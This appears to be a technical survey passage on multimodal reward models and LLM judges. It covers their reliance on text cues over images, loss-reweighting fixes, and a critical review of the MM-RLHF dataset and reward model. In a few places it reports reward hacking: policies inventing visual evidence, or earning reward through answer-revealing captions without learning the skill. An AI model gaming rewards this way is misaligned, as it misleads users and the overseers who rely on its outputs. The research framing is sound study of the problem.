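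The table also shows the margin, which is the gap between the scores of two answers. A small error is less likely to reverse their order when the margin is larger.

| Trained on | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Margin | Accuracy on UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2 |

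Among models of the same size and with the same parent model, the choice of training data changed accuracy by 8 points. The two datasets that concentrate on safety had the lowest connectivity, and the models trained on them did worst. Four datasets are too few to establish that low connectivity explains the lower accuracy, and the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than the one trained on HH-RLHF despite PKU-SafeRLHF's much lower connectivity. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports a similar advantage for matched training and test data among three text-only datasets, where the model trained on a given dataset was usually the best on it.

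For images, Amirloo and colleagues varied the questions directly, but they used DPO to train policies, not reward models. Each policy learned from 5,000 pairs, and GPT-4 wrote the worse answer in each pair by adding errors to the better one. One set covered the full range of VLFeedback's questions, and another used only questions from the LLaVA collection, which the policy had already seen in earlier training. At this size, the wider range of questions brought no clear benefit. The narrower set scored higher on POPE, a hallucination test (87.6 against 85.6), and on MM-Vet (41.5 against 38.0), while the broader set scored higher on another hallucination test and the two tied on open-ended conversation.

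Work on training language models to solve mathematics problems similarly hints that the kind of diversity matters. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) held the number of worked solutions at about 64,000 and varied the number of distinct problems from 500 to 16,000, but average accuracy barely changed. By contrast, *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) found that choosing solutions with more varied approaches, at a fixed budget, improved results by 3.39 to 6.17 points after the same reinforcement learning. Neither experiment involved reward models, and a wider choice of mathematics problems differs from adding charts to a set of photographs.

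In the closest multimodal equivalent for reward models, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) varied how the preference pairs were made. They slightly altered captions from the web, for instance by changing a red fence to a blue one, and treated the original as the better answer. They then trained a linear scoring layer on a frozen Qwen3-VL model. With 15,000 pairs each, training on the altered captions gave higher accuracy than training on RLAIF-V, by 3 to 4 points on Multimodal RewardBench and 2 to 5 on VL-RewardBench. Using four times as many pairs changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

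Captions with altered words are very narrow preference data, yet the 32-billion-parameter reward model trained on them outscored GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench by 6.6 points. Most of that benchmark tests for hallucination, which the altered captions teach the model to detect, so the result is little evidence of how well it judges mathematics. The advantage over training on RLAIF-V also depended on freezing the parent model. When Li, Fan and colleagues trained the whole model on the RLAIF-V pairs, its accuracy rose by 11 points and caught up with that of the model trained on altered captions.

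The result also complicates the explanation for POVID's failure. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may not suit pairs in which one answer is an edit of the other, but edited pairs worked well here. The kind of edit may explain the difference. Altering one colour leaves the author, style and length of a caption almost unchanged, whereas GPT-4V's rewrites in POVID often add irrelevant description that makes the worse answer easy to identify.

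The choice of caption edits affects what a reward model learns, and an overall score may not show the difference. Li, Fan and colleagues split their altered captions by whether CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could detect the change, then trained a scoring layer on each half. The two layers had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points when judging hallucinations.

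## Judging the text without looking at the image

A reward model can rank answers about pictures very accurately without the pictures. Li, Wen and colleagues removed the images from VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, trained an InternVL2-8B reward model on the questions and answers in each, and tested it on held-out pairs from the same dataset. Average accuracy was only 1.2 points lower than with the images. They think this reliance on wording partly explains why their reward models lost about 23 points on other datasets, since the wording that goes with better answers differs from one dataset to another.

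The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent, with and without images.

| Images in training | Images in the test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

Some of these differences amount to only a few pairs. POVID and RLHF-V have 400 test pairs each. On POVID, the text-only model ranked 398 correctly, so images could add at most two correct rankings. On RLHF-V, images raised the number of correct rankings from 342 to 348.

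The reward models in the last row had images throughout training and could have learned to check answers against them, yet removing the images at test time lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points. Even this drop may overstate how much the models used the images, because a question about a missing image is an unfamiliar input, which could itself lower accuracy. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark of biases in multimodal judges, addresses a similar problem by comparing blank images with irrelevant ones, which separates the effect of an image's presence from that of its content.

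### Why training favours the text

The Bradley-Terry loss gives a reward model little reason to use the image once the text predicts the label. The strength with which a pair pushes the two scores apart is

1 − sigmoid(r_better − r_worse).

The Bradley-Terry loss scales each pair's gradient by the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. This probability is 0.5 when the two responses have equal scores. If a cue in the wording makes the preferred response score 3 points higher, the probability falls to about 0.05, and the model learns little more about the image from that pair. In POVID, the text predicts almost every label, so a model can bring its training loss close to zero without using the images.

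Text cues are probably also easier to learn. Li and colleagues point out that an image contains a lot of fine detail, such as textures and backgrounds, while an answer is short. They tested whether finer visual detail would help by varying the number of patches, the sub-images into which the model divides a picture before encoding it. More patches generally improved transfer for the reward models trained on POVID and RLHF-V, but did not change in-distribution accuracy. The gains were small, and going from six patches, the maximum in the main experiments, to twelve barely reduced the reliance on text. They also kept the image encoder frozen, so their reward models could learn to use its output differently but could not learn to extract new details.

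### Shortcut-failure degradation

High accuracy without images shows that the text contains usable cues. To measure whether those cues cause errors on other datasets, Li and colleagues introduced shortcut-failure degradation. They train two reward models from the same parent on the same pairs, one with images and one without. The text-only model then ranks the pairs in another dataset, which divides them into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. Shortcut-failure degradation is the other model's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second:

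acc(text-only model right) − acc(text-only model wrong).

Suppose the text-only model ranks 60 of 100 new pairs correctly. The model trained with images gets 51 of those 60 right (85%) but only 18 of the remaining 40 (45%), a drop of 40 percentage points.

The actual figure ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six transfers between datasets and averaged 39.5. Reward models trained with images therefore did much worse on the pairs that the text-only models misjudged.

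The figure probably overstates their reliance on text. Two reward models with the same base model and training pairs will tend to fail on the same difficult or mislabelled pairs, even if one uses images well. A useful baseline would train two models with images, starting from different random seeds, and use one to divide the pairs for the other. If that also produced a gap of 30 points, most of the 39.5-point gap would reflect shared difficulty.

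### Length and other cues

Answer length is the most obvious text cue. The better answer is longer in 31.5% of POVID pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs. A reward model that learned from POVID to favour short answers would be wrong on about two-thirds of RLHF-V pairs, and one that learned from RLHF-V to favour long answers would do equally badly on POVID. This difference in length may have contributed to the reversed rankings that Amirloo and colleagues found between the two datasets.

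Length explains only part of the text-only models' accuracy. On VLFeedback, always choosing the longer answer would beat guessing by about 10 points, while the text-only model beats guessing by 35. Li and colleagues also removed test pairs until the better answer was equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one. The text-only models lost only a little accuracy on this test, where length can't help, which suggests they also use other cues in the text.

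On POVID, a reward model can also learn to treat the extra description in GPT-4V's rewrites as a sign of the worse answer, without checking whether the description is true. When Li and colleagues slightly edited both answers in one POVID pair, the models trained with and without images both failed to score the better answer higher. One pair is weak evidence, but this cue would explain how a reward model can score 100% on POVID and 47.8% on RLHF-V.

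The cues in VLFeedback are harder to identify. Its answers come from twelve models of very different quality, so a reward model might learn to recognise the style of the stronger ones. This is a guess, and there may be cues other than length and style. Li and colleagues consider it impractical to remove every cue from a dataset, so they changed the training procedure.

### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

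Their method trains two reward models side by side, starting from the same weights. The main model receives the image, question and answers, while the auxiliary model receives only the text. Each calculates its Bradley-Terry loss on every pair, and the main model's loss is then multiplied by

weight = L_text / (L_text + L_multimodal).

Suppose the text-only loss on one pair is 1.2 and the main model's loss is 0.2. The weight is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.2) = 0.86. A loss of 1.2 means the text-only model gave the better answer a 30% chance of winning, so the wording was misleading. The main model gave that answer an 82% chance. On a second pair, the text-only loss is 0.1 and the main model's loss is again 0.2, so the weight is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.33. The first pair therefore counts 2.6 times as much as the second.

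The training procedure treats each loss weight as a fixed number, so the main model can't reduce its loss by changing the weights. The text-only model trains on its own unweighted loss, and developers discard it after training. Scoring answers then takes the same amount of compute as before, though training has to run two models.

Li and colleagues also justify the weight with information theory. If the losses measure uncertainty about the label, the image removes a share

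ρ = (L_text − L_multimodal) / L_text

of the uncertainty that remains after reading the text, and the weight equals 1 / (2 − ρ). If the image adds nothing, ρ is 0 and the weight is 0.5. If the image settles the matter, ρ is 1 and so is the weight. In the first example above, ρ is 0.83. In the second it is −1, which is impossible for a true share of uncertainty. It means only that the main model did worse on that pair than the model without the image, so the theory is a rough guide for individual pairs.

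Reweighting raised average out-of-distribution accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5%, while in-distribution accuracy fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%. Shortcut-failure degradation fell in all six transfers, which suggests that much of it had reflected a real reliance on text. Smaller parent models gained less, 6.4 points with 2 billion parameters and 6.8 with 4 billion. The reweighted 8-billion-parameter models also picked better answers in best-of-64 tests.

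The method cut the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy from about 23 points to 12 without adding pairs or new kinds of image, so roughly half of the original gap was avoidable with the same narrow datasets. More varied data might also have reduced the gap, but only if the new pairs contradicted the old text cues.

The method may give extra influence to faulty labels. If an annotator marks the wrong answer as better, both models may have a high loss on the pair. Two losses of 2.0 give a weight of 0.5, more than the 0.33 for the correctly labelled second pair above. The gains suggest that this did little harm in these three datasets, but the method might do worse on a dataset with more labelling errors.

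### General models used as judges

Li and colleagues' reward models were trained on narrow preference data, but models without such training can rely just as little on the image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) prompted six general vision-language models to compare answers with and without the image. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of them, after Zou and colleagues corrected faulty labels in both benchmarks.

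| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without image | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 56.3 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 59.5 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 65.5 | 56.0 | 54.1 |

Including the image raised scores by about 4 points at most, and two of the six models scored slightly higher on MLLM-as-a-Judge without it. Narrow preference data may lead a reward model to ignore images, but it can't be the only cause.

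Zou and colleagues trace the problem to a preference for informative answers, meaning those with more explanation, context or examples than a minimal reply. In one pair, the question is what a park is called. One answer gives a name, supposedly inscribed on a bench, while the other correctly explains that the picture doesn't show the name. The judge picked the answer with the invented name. When the same model was asked the question directly, it replied that the image didn't show the name.

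GPT-4o ranked 85.3% of pairs correctly when the better answer was the more informative one, but only 26.3% when it was the less informative one. Some of that 59-point gap may arise because the second kind of pair is harder, since a detailed answer often loses because of an error that can only be seen by checking the image. But difficulty alone would push accuracy towards 50%, so 26.3% indicates a bias towards detail itself. When Zou and colleagues padded the shorter answers with repetition until the lengths nearly matched, the gap narrowed only to 44.6 points.

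A judge may also choose the wrong answer because it misreads the picture. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, distinguished this from cases where the judge can read the picture but doesn't use what it reads. They took correct answers, changed only a visual detail such as a colour or a number, and had judges compare the two versions. They also asked each judge about the detail directly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misjudged 30.5% of the pairs, made up of 14.0% where it also got the direct question wrong and 16.4% where it got that question right. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a dedicated judge, these two shares were 9.4% and 14.1%.

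More than half of the errors came from judges that could apparently read the relevant detail, although some of their direct answers may have been lucky guesses. The judges were more than 80% accurate when the worse answer contained faulty reasoning as well as a wrong visual detail, but their accuracy fell by more than 10% when the visual detail was the only error.

### Text cues that reflect quality

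A reward model can sometimes judge an answer correctly from the text alone. An answer that contradicts itself, ignores the question or adds two numbers incorrectly is worse whatever the picture shows. Some of the text-only model's 85.4% on VLFeedback must come from recognising faults like these. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also found in *BaseReward* that text-only preference data improves multimodal reward models, which suggests that wording is relevant to quality.

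Li and colleagues' text-only models transferred poorly, which suggests that they relied mostly on shortcuts. Giving the text cues less weight raised accuracy on other datasets by 10.4 points, but it should have lowered accuracy if the cues had mostly been fair signs of quality. This is good evidence that the cues in these three datasets hurt the reward models' accuracy on new data more than they helped it. It doesn't show that every text cue is harmful, and the method can't distinguish useful cues from misleading ones.

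Ye and colleagues take a more selective approach with text-only reward models. Developers name the features they consider irrelevant, such as length or an agreeable tone, and the training loss adds a penalty equal to the square of each feature's correlation with the reward. This can deal with several cues at once and leaves other signs of quality alone, but it doesn't protect against cues that nobody thought to measure, such as the surplus description in POVID.

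Zou and colleagues' results show that a judge can become less accurate when it penalizes detail too readily. The more informative answer is the better one in 68% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, so preferring it is a fairly good rule there. In one experiment, GPT-4o answered the question itself before comparing both candidates with its own answer. Its accuracy rose by 5.5 points on pairs where the more informative answer was worse, but fell by 4.6 points on pairs where that answer was better, because GPT-4o now rejected correct details that its own answer had left out. Overall accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

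A different procedure, which Zou and colleagues call BIRCH, keeps the detail in the answers and checks it. The judge corrects both candidates against the image, merges the corrected versions into one reference answer, and compares the originals with that reference. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%, with gains both when the more informative answer was better and when it was worse. In the second case it still ranked only 45.3% of pairs correctly, so an explicit check doesn't remove the preference for more informative answers.

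### Charts and mathematics

Li and colleagues mention medical images and technical diagrams only as examples of where a text shortcut could fail, so applying their finding to the subjects that *MM-RLHF* names is an inference, though a plausible one. If two answers about a bar chart differ only in that one says "the third quarter" and the other "the fourth", a reward model has almost no basis for choosing between them without the image.

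Suppose the text reveals the worse answer in a share q of pairs. A reward model that ranks all of those correctly and guesses on the rest has an accuracy of

q + (1 − q) / 2.

Accuracy is 85% if q is 70%, as it might be for descriptions of photographs, and 60% if q is 20%, as it might be for charts. The reward model behaves the same way in both cases, and only the usefulness of the text differs. LLaVA-Critic's score of about 60% on mathematics would fit this account, but it would also fit a model that can't solve the problems.

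Gui, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested this more directly in *RelPRM*, using VisualPRM, a process reward model that scores each step of a solution. For each of 100 visual reasoning questions, they selected one step that makes a calculation and one that describes a relation in the image, and wrote a correct and an incorrect version of each. VisualPRM scored the correct version higher for 95% of the calculations but only 64% of the visual relations.

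In one triangle problem, changing 20 cos(60°) = 10 to 20 cos(60°) = 11 lowered the step's score from 0.818 to 0.037. Anyone can spot that error without the figure. Calling the side next to the marked angle the "opposite" side raised the score from 0.924 to 0.963, and one can catch that error only by checking the figure.

A text shortcut would produce this pattern, which appears here in mathematics rather than in descriptions of photographs. However, a lack of mathematical training data can't explain it, because VisualPRM's training set includes geometry problems and tables. Gui and colleagues partly blame the labels, which estimate for each step whether a solution containing it reaches the right answer. A solution can include a false statement about a figure and still reach the right answer, so the false statement may get a good label. The parent model may also be bad at reading relations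 in figures, and the test can't distinguish that from ignoring the image. Training on generated figures with verified relations raised accuracy on the relations to 82%.

VisualPRM can reward reasoning steps that rely on things absent from the figure. In an example from *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), it rewarded a fluent step that relied on a "cylindrical hole" the figure doesn't contain. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a policy trained on rewards only loosely tied to the image can learn to invent visual evidence.

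Wang, Guan and colleagues address the problem when the model scores an answer, without changing the preference data. The policy lists the visual facts that its solution depends on, and a separate model extracts facts from the image. A matching procedure gives each listed fact a support score between 0 and 1, then takes the geometric mean of the scores, which a single unsupported fact can lower sharply. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.68 but a geometric mean of 0.29. When the geometric mean is low, the procedure moves the rewards for steps that depend on the image towards zero.

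With this check, Qwen3-VL-235B's score for identifying correct and incorrect steps rose from 58.5 to 65.5 out of 100. GPT-4o-mini's rose by less than a point. When Wang, Guan and colleagues deliberately corrupted the extracted facts, performance fell steadily, so the benefit depends on reading the image accurately.

Adding mathematics questions to a preference dataset won't necessarily make a reward model use the figures. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) trained policies on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. Training without the diagrams produced much of the same improvement as training with them, presumably because the text contained much of the necessary information. On a second task, which required the image, training with grey rectangles in place of the pictures brought essentially no improvement. But when the prompts included captions that revealed the answers,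 policies trained with the real images earned nearly full reward without learning the visual skill.

These experiments trained policies with automatically checked answers, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models. If the same holds for preference pairs, the number of charts and diagrams in a dataset is a poor measure of its breadth. A better measure would be the number of pairs in which a judge needs the image to tell which answer is better.

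## Broader human-ranked data: the MM-RLHF experiment

To address the problem of narrow data, Zhang and colleagues built MM-RLHF, a dataset with human rankings, answers from stronger models and a wider range of questions. They used it to train a reward model, MM-RLHF-Reward, from LLaVA-OV-7B, which is also LLaVA-Critic's base model. On pairs from the same dataset, MM-RLHF-Reward was 85% accurate, while LLaVA-Critic's best result was 45%. On VL-RewardBench, which another team built, MM-RLHF-Reward ranked answers to reasoning questions no better than LLaVA-OV-7B did.

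### From 10 million questions to 30,000

Zhang and colleagues took their image questions from five existing collections, including VLFeedback and LLaVA-RLHF, the datasets they criticise. Both are far too small to have supplied most of the material. After splitting conversations into single questions, they had over 10 million.

They sorted the image questions by format. Short-answer questions made up 84%, long-answer 12% and multiple-choice 4%, but the target ratio was 5:4:1. Then they used CLIP to turn each image into a vector, grouped the vectors into 100 clusters, and drew a set number of questions at random from each cluster.

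Sampling by cluster makes rare kinds of images more common in the sample. Suppose a collection has 900 beach photographs and 100 geometry diagrams. A random sample of 100 images would contain about 10 diagrams, whereas drawing 50 images from each cluster would give 50 diagrams.

The final set has 29,997 questions:

- 12,063 short-answer questions about images
- 9,575 long-answer questions about images
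- 2,125 multiple-choice questions about images
- 4,235 questions about videos
- 1,999 safety questions

Zhang and colleagues label clusters in a diagram, including mathematics, tables, maps, medicine and geometric shapes, along with birds, horses and beaches, so MM-RLHF covers subjects that LLaVA-RLHF lacks. But they count questions only by format, so the number about mathematics or charts is unknown. They place mathematics under multiple-choice questions, which make up only 7% of the total.

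The clusters also depend only on how the images look. The same chart can appear with a question about the colour of a bar or one that requires adding up four bars, and only the second tests much skill. Sampling by image also can't ensure that a judge needs the image to tell which answer is better.

### Answers, rankings and reasons

Four models answered each image and safety question: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-OV-72B. Three models answered the video questions. Over 50 annotators then spent two months judging the answers, while eight experts checked their work and sent back poor annotations.

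The annotators rated helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, the same three criteria as in VLFeedback. They also ranked the answers overall and wrote down their reasons. Ranking the answers overall avoids the errors that come from averaging the ratings. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed.

The rankings yield over 120,000 preference pairs, about four per question. MM-RLHF is large for a human-ranked dataset, but VLFeedback has nearly three times as many questions and over three times as many pairs, so size can't explain any advantage MM-RLHF has over it as training data.

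### A critique before the score

MM-RLHF-Reward keeps its parent model's word-prediction layer and uses it to generate a critique of an answer. It adds a scoring layer that computes a number from the question, the answer and the critique.

Training combines two losses. The critique loss is minus the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each successive token of a reference critique. The scoring loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with the critiques included:

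−log sigmoid(r(better answer, its critique) − r(worse answer, its critique)).

In one example, the question is whether California has a higher value than Alaska on a map of US poverty rates. Both answers correctly say that it does, but one places California in the 8.7%–10.3% range and the other in the 10.4%–14.4% range. The annotator preferred the first and wrote that the second had the right answer but an incorrect description. This is a good test of whether a reward model uses the image, because choosing between the two ranges requires the map.

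Reasons this short didn't improve the reward model much, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o expand them into full paragraphs. They told it to keep to the annotator's comment and avoid speculation. For the worse answer about California, GPT-4o wrote that the error was in the shading ranges, a detail the annotator hadn't given. The expanded critiques are therefore partly machine-written, even though people decided the rankings.

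The scoring layer is trained on reference critiques, but in use it receives critiques that the model writes, which may be wrong. If the model writes that 10.4%–14.4% is the correct range, the scoring layer has not been trained to discount that claim.

### Results on MM-RLHF's own benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested several versions on the 170 pairs in MM-RLHF-RewardBench. The table gives the percentage of pairs each version ranked correctly and the percentage of questions for which it ranked every pair correctly.

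| Version | Pairs | Questions with every pair right |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring layer only | 75 | 50 |
| Critiques learned from the annotators' own words | 79 | 57 |
| Critiques learned from GPT-4o's expansions | 85 | 67 |
| Human critique supplied during the test | 93 | 87 |

The plain scoring layer achieved most of the improvement over LLaVA-Critic without critiques, and was about as accurate as GPT-4o, which scored 74%. On multiple-choice questions, which include mathematics, the scoring layer reached 90%, against 38% for LLaVA-Critic. Taken alone, this is the paper's strongest evidence for the proposed repair.

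However, some of the improvement probably comes from eliminating ties, since a scoring layer almost never gives two answers the same score. A layer that assigned scores at random would be right about 50% of the time, so if ties explain the parent model's 24%, eliminating them would account for roughly half of the increase from 24% to 75%.

It is harder to judge how much the critiques helped, because the test seems to contain only 46 questions, so an increase from 50% to 67% is eight questions. The baseline's overall scores also don't match its category scores, which imply that it got every pair right for 26 questions, or 57%. If the category scores are correct, learning from the annotators' own words made no difference on the stricter measure, and learning from the expansions added five questions.

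The critiques helped mainly with long answers, where accuracy rose from 70% to 100%, and with video, where it rose from 70% to 92%. Accuracy rose by only 3 points on multiple choice and fell from 79% to 71% on short answers. This pattern makes sense if a critique is most useful for finding one error in several paragraphs. The critiques therefore did little for the category containing mathematics.

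The 93% in the last row shows that the scoring layer can use a good critique, so the main weakness is the critiques the model writes. Safety is an exception, since accuracy there was only 69% even with human critiques. Users couldn't obtain the 93% themselves, because a human critique often reveals which answer is worse. Zhang and colleagues also tried averaging the scores from several sampled critiques, but this lowered performance, which they attribute to occasional inaccurate critiques.

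### The advantage of a familiar test

These results are weak evidence that the reward model generalises, because the 170 test pairs come from MM-RLHF and have the same answer models, annotators and rules as the training pairs. A reward model could also learn to recognise the errors that annotators planted to break ties, as other reward models learned to recognise GPT-4V's edits in POVID. Zhang and colleagues presumably kept the test questions out of the training set, but they don't say so.

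*R1-Reward* (2025), a later paper that appears to have the same lead author, says that MM-RLHF-Reward's training data closely matches the benchmark and that this limits the model's ability to generalise. *MM-RLHF* had made much the same criticism of LLaVA-Critic three months earlier.

*R1-Reward* also reports other judges' scores on the 170 pairs. IXC-2.5-Reward, a scalar reward model from another team, scored 71%, so LLaVA-Critic's poor result isn't typical of all reward models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general commercial model, scored 82%, the same as *R1-Reward* reports for MM-RLHF-Reward. GPT-4o scored only 58%, 16 points below its score in *MM-RLHF*. The two papers may have used different prompts or handled ties differently, which could explain the drop. Either difference would make comparisons between prompted judges and trained scoring layers unreliable.

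Zhang, Yang and colleagues measure the advantage more directly in *BaseReward*, which compares training sets. About half of the 200,000 pairs in the R1-Reward mixture come from MM-RLHF. The reward model trained on this mixture scored 89.4% on MM-RLHF's benchmark, 25 points above the one trained on MMPR, but scored 3 points below that model on VL-RewardBench.

### Reasoning on VL-RewardBench

VL-RewardBench is an outside test whose reasoning pairs include visual mathematics. The table compares the accuracy of MM-RLHF-Reward and its parent model, in percent.

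| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 32.2 | 20.1 | 57.1 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 45.0 | 50.5 | 57.6 |
| Change | +12.8 | +30.4 | +0.5 |

The model improved a lot on hallucination and moderately on general questions, but hardly at all on reasoning, where the half-point gain amounts to one or two of the 318 pairs. If earlier reward models had failed mainly because their preference data lacked mathematics and specialised subjects, a broader dataset should have helped most with reasoning.

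The comparison has a serious flaw, because the parent model, LLaVA-OV-7B, was prompted to judge the answers, while MM-RLHF-Reward scored them with its new layer. This difference in method could have raised or lowered any of the three scores. A fairer baseline would be LLaVA-OV-7B with the same scoring layer, trained on narrow data.

Even the gain on hallucination may not reflect much skill. Prompted small models score well below 50% in this category because the benchmark filters for hard pairs. Guessing at random would raise the parent's score by 30 points, the same gain that MM-RLHF training produced. A model with real skill can still score 50% on deliberately deceptive pairs, but that score can't distinguish it from a model that guesses.

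*R1-Reward* reports that LLaVA-Critic, the model that supposedly overfits, scores higher than MM-RLHF-Reward on general questions (54.6%) and reasoning (59.1%), and 12 points lower on hallucination (38.3%). The reasoning difference is too small to matter, but these scores give no sign that MM-RLHF made a reward model better at judging reasoning than LLaVA-Critic's narrower data did.

Missing skill in LLaVA-OV-7B could explain this, since 2,125 multiple-choice questions on many subjects probably wouldn't teach it to solve the problems.

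MM-RLHF's effect on policies is similarly uneven. When Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-OV-7B directly on the dataset with their version of DPO, its win rate on WildVision, a conversation benchmark, rose from 15.2% to 37.2%, and its average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2% to 13.9%. Its score on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, rose only from 74.0% to 74.5%. On MathVista it gained over 2 points with two kinds of prompt and lost 0.3 with a third. The policy was already fairly good at charts, so it had less room to improve there than in conversation. But it also gained just 2 points on MathVerse, where it started at only 16.4%.

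### Multimodal RewardBench

Multimodal RewardBench is a better test of specialised subjects because Yasunaga and colleagues didn't select its pairs to fool small models. *MM-RLHF* has no results on this benchmark, and the *MM-RLHF* preprint doesn't seem to have changed since its first version of 14 February 2025. The table gives accuracies in percent from *R1-Reward*.

| Judge | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | Safety | Overall |
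|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF-Reward, 7B | 54.3 | 58.4 | 57.9 | 92.9 | 67.1 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward, 7B | 56.8 | 63.0 | 50.5 | 89.9 | 66.6 |
| InternVL3-8B, prompted | 60.5 | 65.1 | 56.6 | 59.3 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, prompted | 70.2 | 73.3 | 58.9 | 90.1 | 70.9 |

MM-RLHF-Reward is excellent on safety but weak in the subjects that the repair was supposed to address. Its 54.3% on knowledge is barely distinguishable from guessing, since the margin of error is about 4 points for the full set of 630 pairs. The margin may be slightly wider if some of those pairs were not released, as *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) counts only 4,711 of the original 5,211 pairs as released. InternVL3-8B, a general model of about the same size, did better on knowledge and mathematics without any training as a judge.

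*R1-Reward* doesn't include LLaVA-OV-7B in this comparison, so we can't tell how much MM-RLHF training changed these scores. The parent model may have been even worse at mathematics. But a small improvement from a low starting point wouldn't show that broader human-ranked data repairs the fault, because a reward model that ranks 58% of mathematics pairs correctly still gives a poor signal.

Later parent models have improved far more in these subjects. In *MSRL*, Wang, Huo and colleagues report 69.7% on knowledge for Qwen3-VL-8B and 94.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, both simply prompted to judge. They took their figures for MM-RLHF-Reward from *R1-Reward*, so those figures are not a second test. No independent team seems to have retested MM-RLHF-Reward on this benchmark.

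Other results in *BaseReward* are more favourable to MM-RLHF. With the stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the parent, a reward model trained on the mixture that is about half MM-RLHF scored 68.4% on knowledge, against 61.6% with RLAIF-V and 59.2% with MMPR. On mathematics, the mixture gave 79.0% and MMPR 75.1%. This is probably the best evidence that MM-RLHF's pairs can help in specialised subjects when the parent is capable enough to benefit. But *BaseReward* doesn't report results for MM-RLHF alone with this parent.

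### Conflicting tests of the critiques

Writing a critique first made a reward model more accurate in one later experiment but not in another. Both experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the R1-Reward mixture, with GPT-4o writing the reference critiques. The table gives average accuracy over VL-RewardBench's three categories, in percent.

| Experiment | Scoring layer only | Critique, then score |
|---|---|---|
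| *R1-Reward* | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| *BaseReward* | 75.6 | 62.8 |

The critique model scored about the same both times, while the plain scoring layer improved by 22 points. Since the data and parent model were the same, the improvement probably came from better training settings. The critique model's advantage in *R1-Reward* may have come from a poorly trained baseline, and the same could be true of the original experiment.

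Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that the plain scoring layer did much better on mathematics (78.5% against 63.4%), while the critique model did much better on safety (78.5% against 42.9%). They conclude that a critique model depends heavily on the quality of its critiques and that poor critiques can make it perform worse. This fits the original experiment, where supplying human critiques raised accuracy from 85% to 93%. They add that human-written critiques are hard to obtain in large numbers.

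### The case for human annotators

To support their view that current models can't label preference data reliably, Zhang and colleagues give examples of four problems:

- The question and its multiple-choice options conflict. A model picks an option anyway and gives a plausible reason, while the annotators reject every answer and write a better one.
- The question lacks necessary information. A geometry problem asks for the length of a side that the given conditions don't determine. Two models attempt it, and GPT-4o ranks one of the wrong solutions highest. The annotators recognise that the problem has no solution as stated.
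- The image doesn't contain what the question asks about. The models answer regardless, and a model acting as judge favours the answer closest to its own reading.
- Two long answers are both good but contain different small errors, which a model acting as judge overlooks.

The geometry example is especially relevant to the claim about mathematics, because many labels like GPT-4o's would teach a reward model to prefer a confident false solution to an honest statement that the problem is incomplete. Adding more geometry problems labelled by GPT-4o would strengthen that preference, so broader data and human labels could plausibly work better together than separately.

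However, Zhang and colleagues picked these examples to support their argument and don't report how common such cases are. Their other evidence is that GPT-4o does much worse than human experts at comparing answers. Since the human rankings serve as the correct labels, every disagreement counts as GPT-4o's mistake. Some of these may be the annotators' mistakes, particularly on specialised questions. A fair comparison would have a second group of experts judge the disputed pairs without knowing who had labelled them.

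Human annotation is also expensive. At eight minutes each, the 9,575 long-answer questions alone take nearly 1,300 hours. Zhang and colleagues suggest using their reward model alongside human annotators to reduce the cost, but a model near chance on specialised knowledge wouldn't help much with the questions that need experts most.

### Separating breadth from the other changes

Even if MM-RLHF-Reward had done well on every outside test, the experiment couldn't have shown that broader questions were responsible. Besides its different range of questions, MM-RLHF differs from LLaVA-Critic's training data in having stronger answer models, mostly different labellers, and annotators who write new answers to break ties. The reward model also outputs a number instead of a written verdict, and it learns from critiques that originated with humans.

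Any one of these could raise accuracy on its own. For instance, a reward model could learn finer distinctions from pairs of the stronger models' answers even if every image were a photograph.

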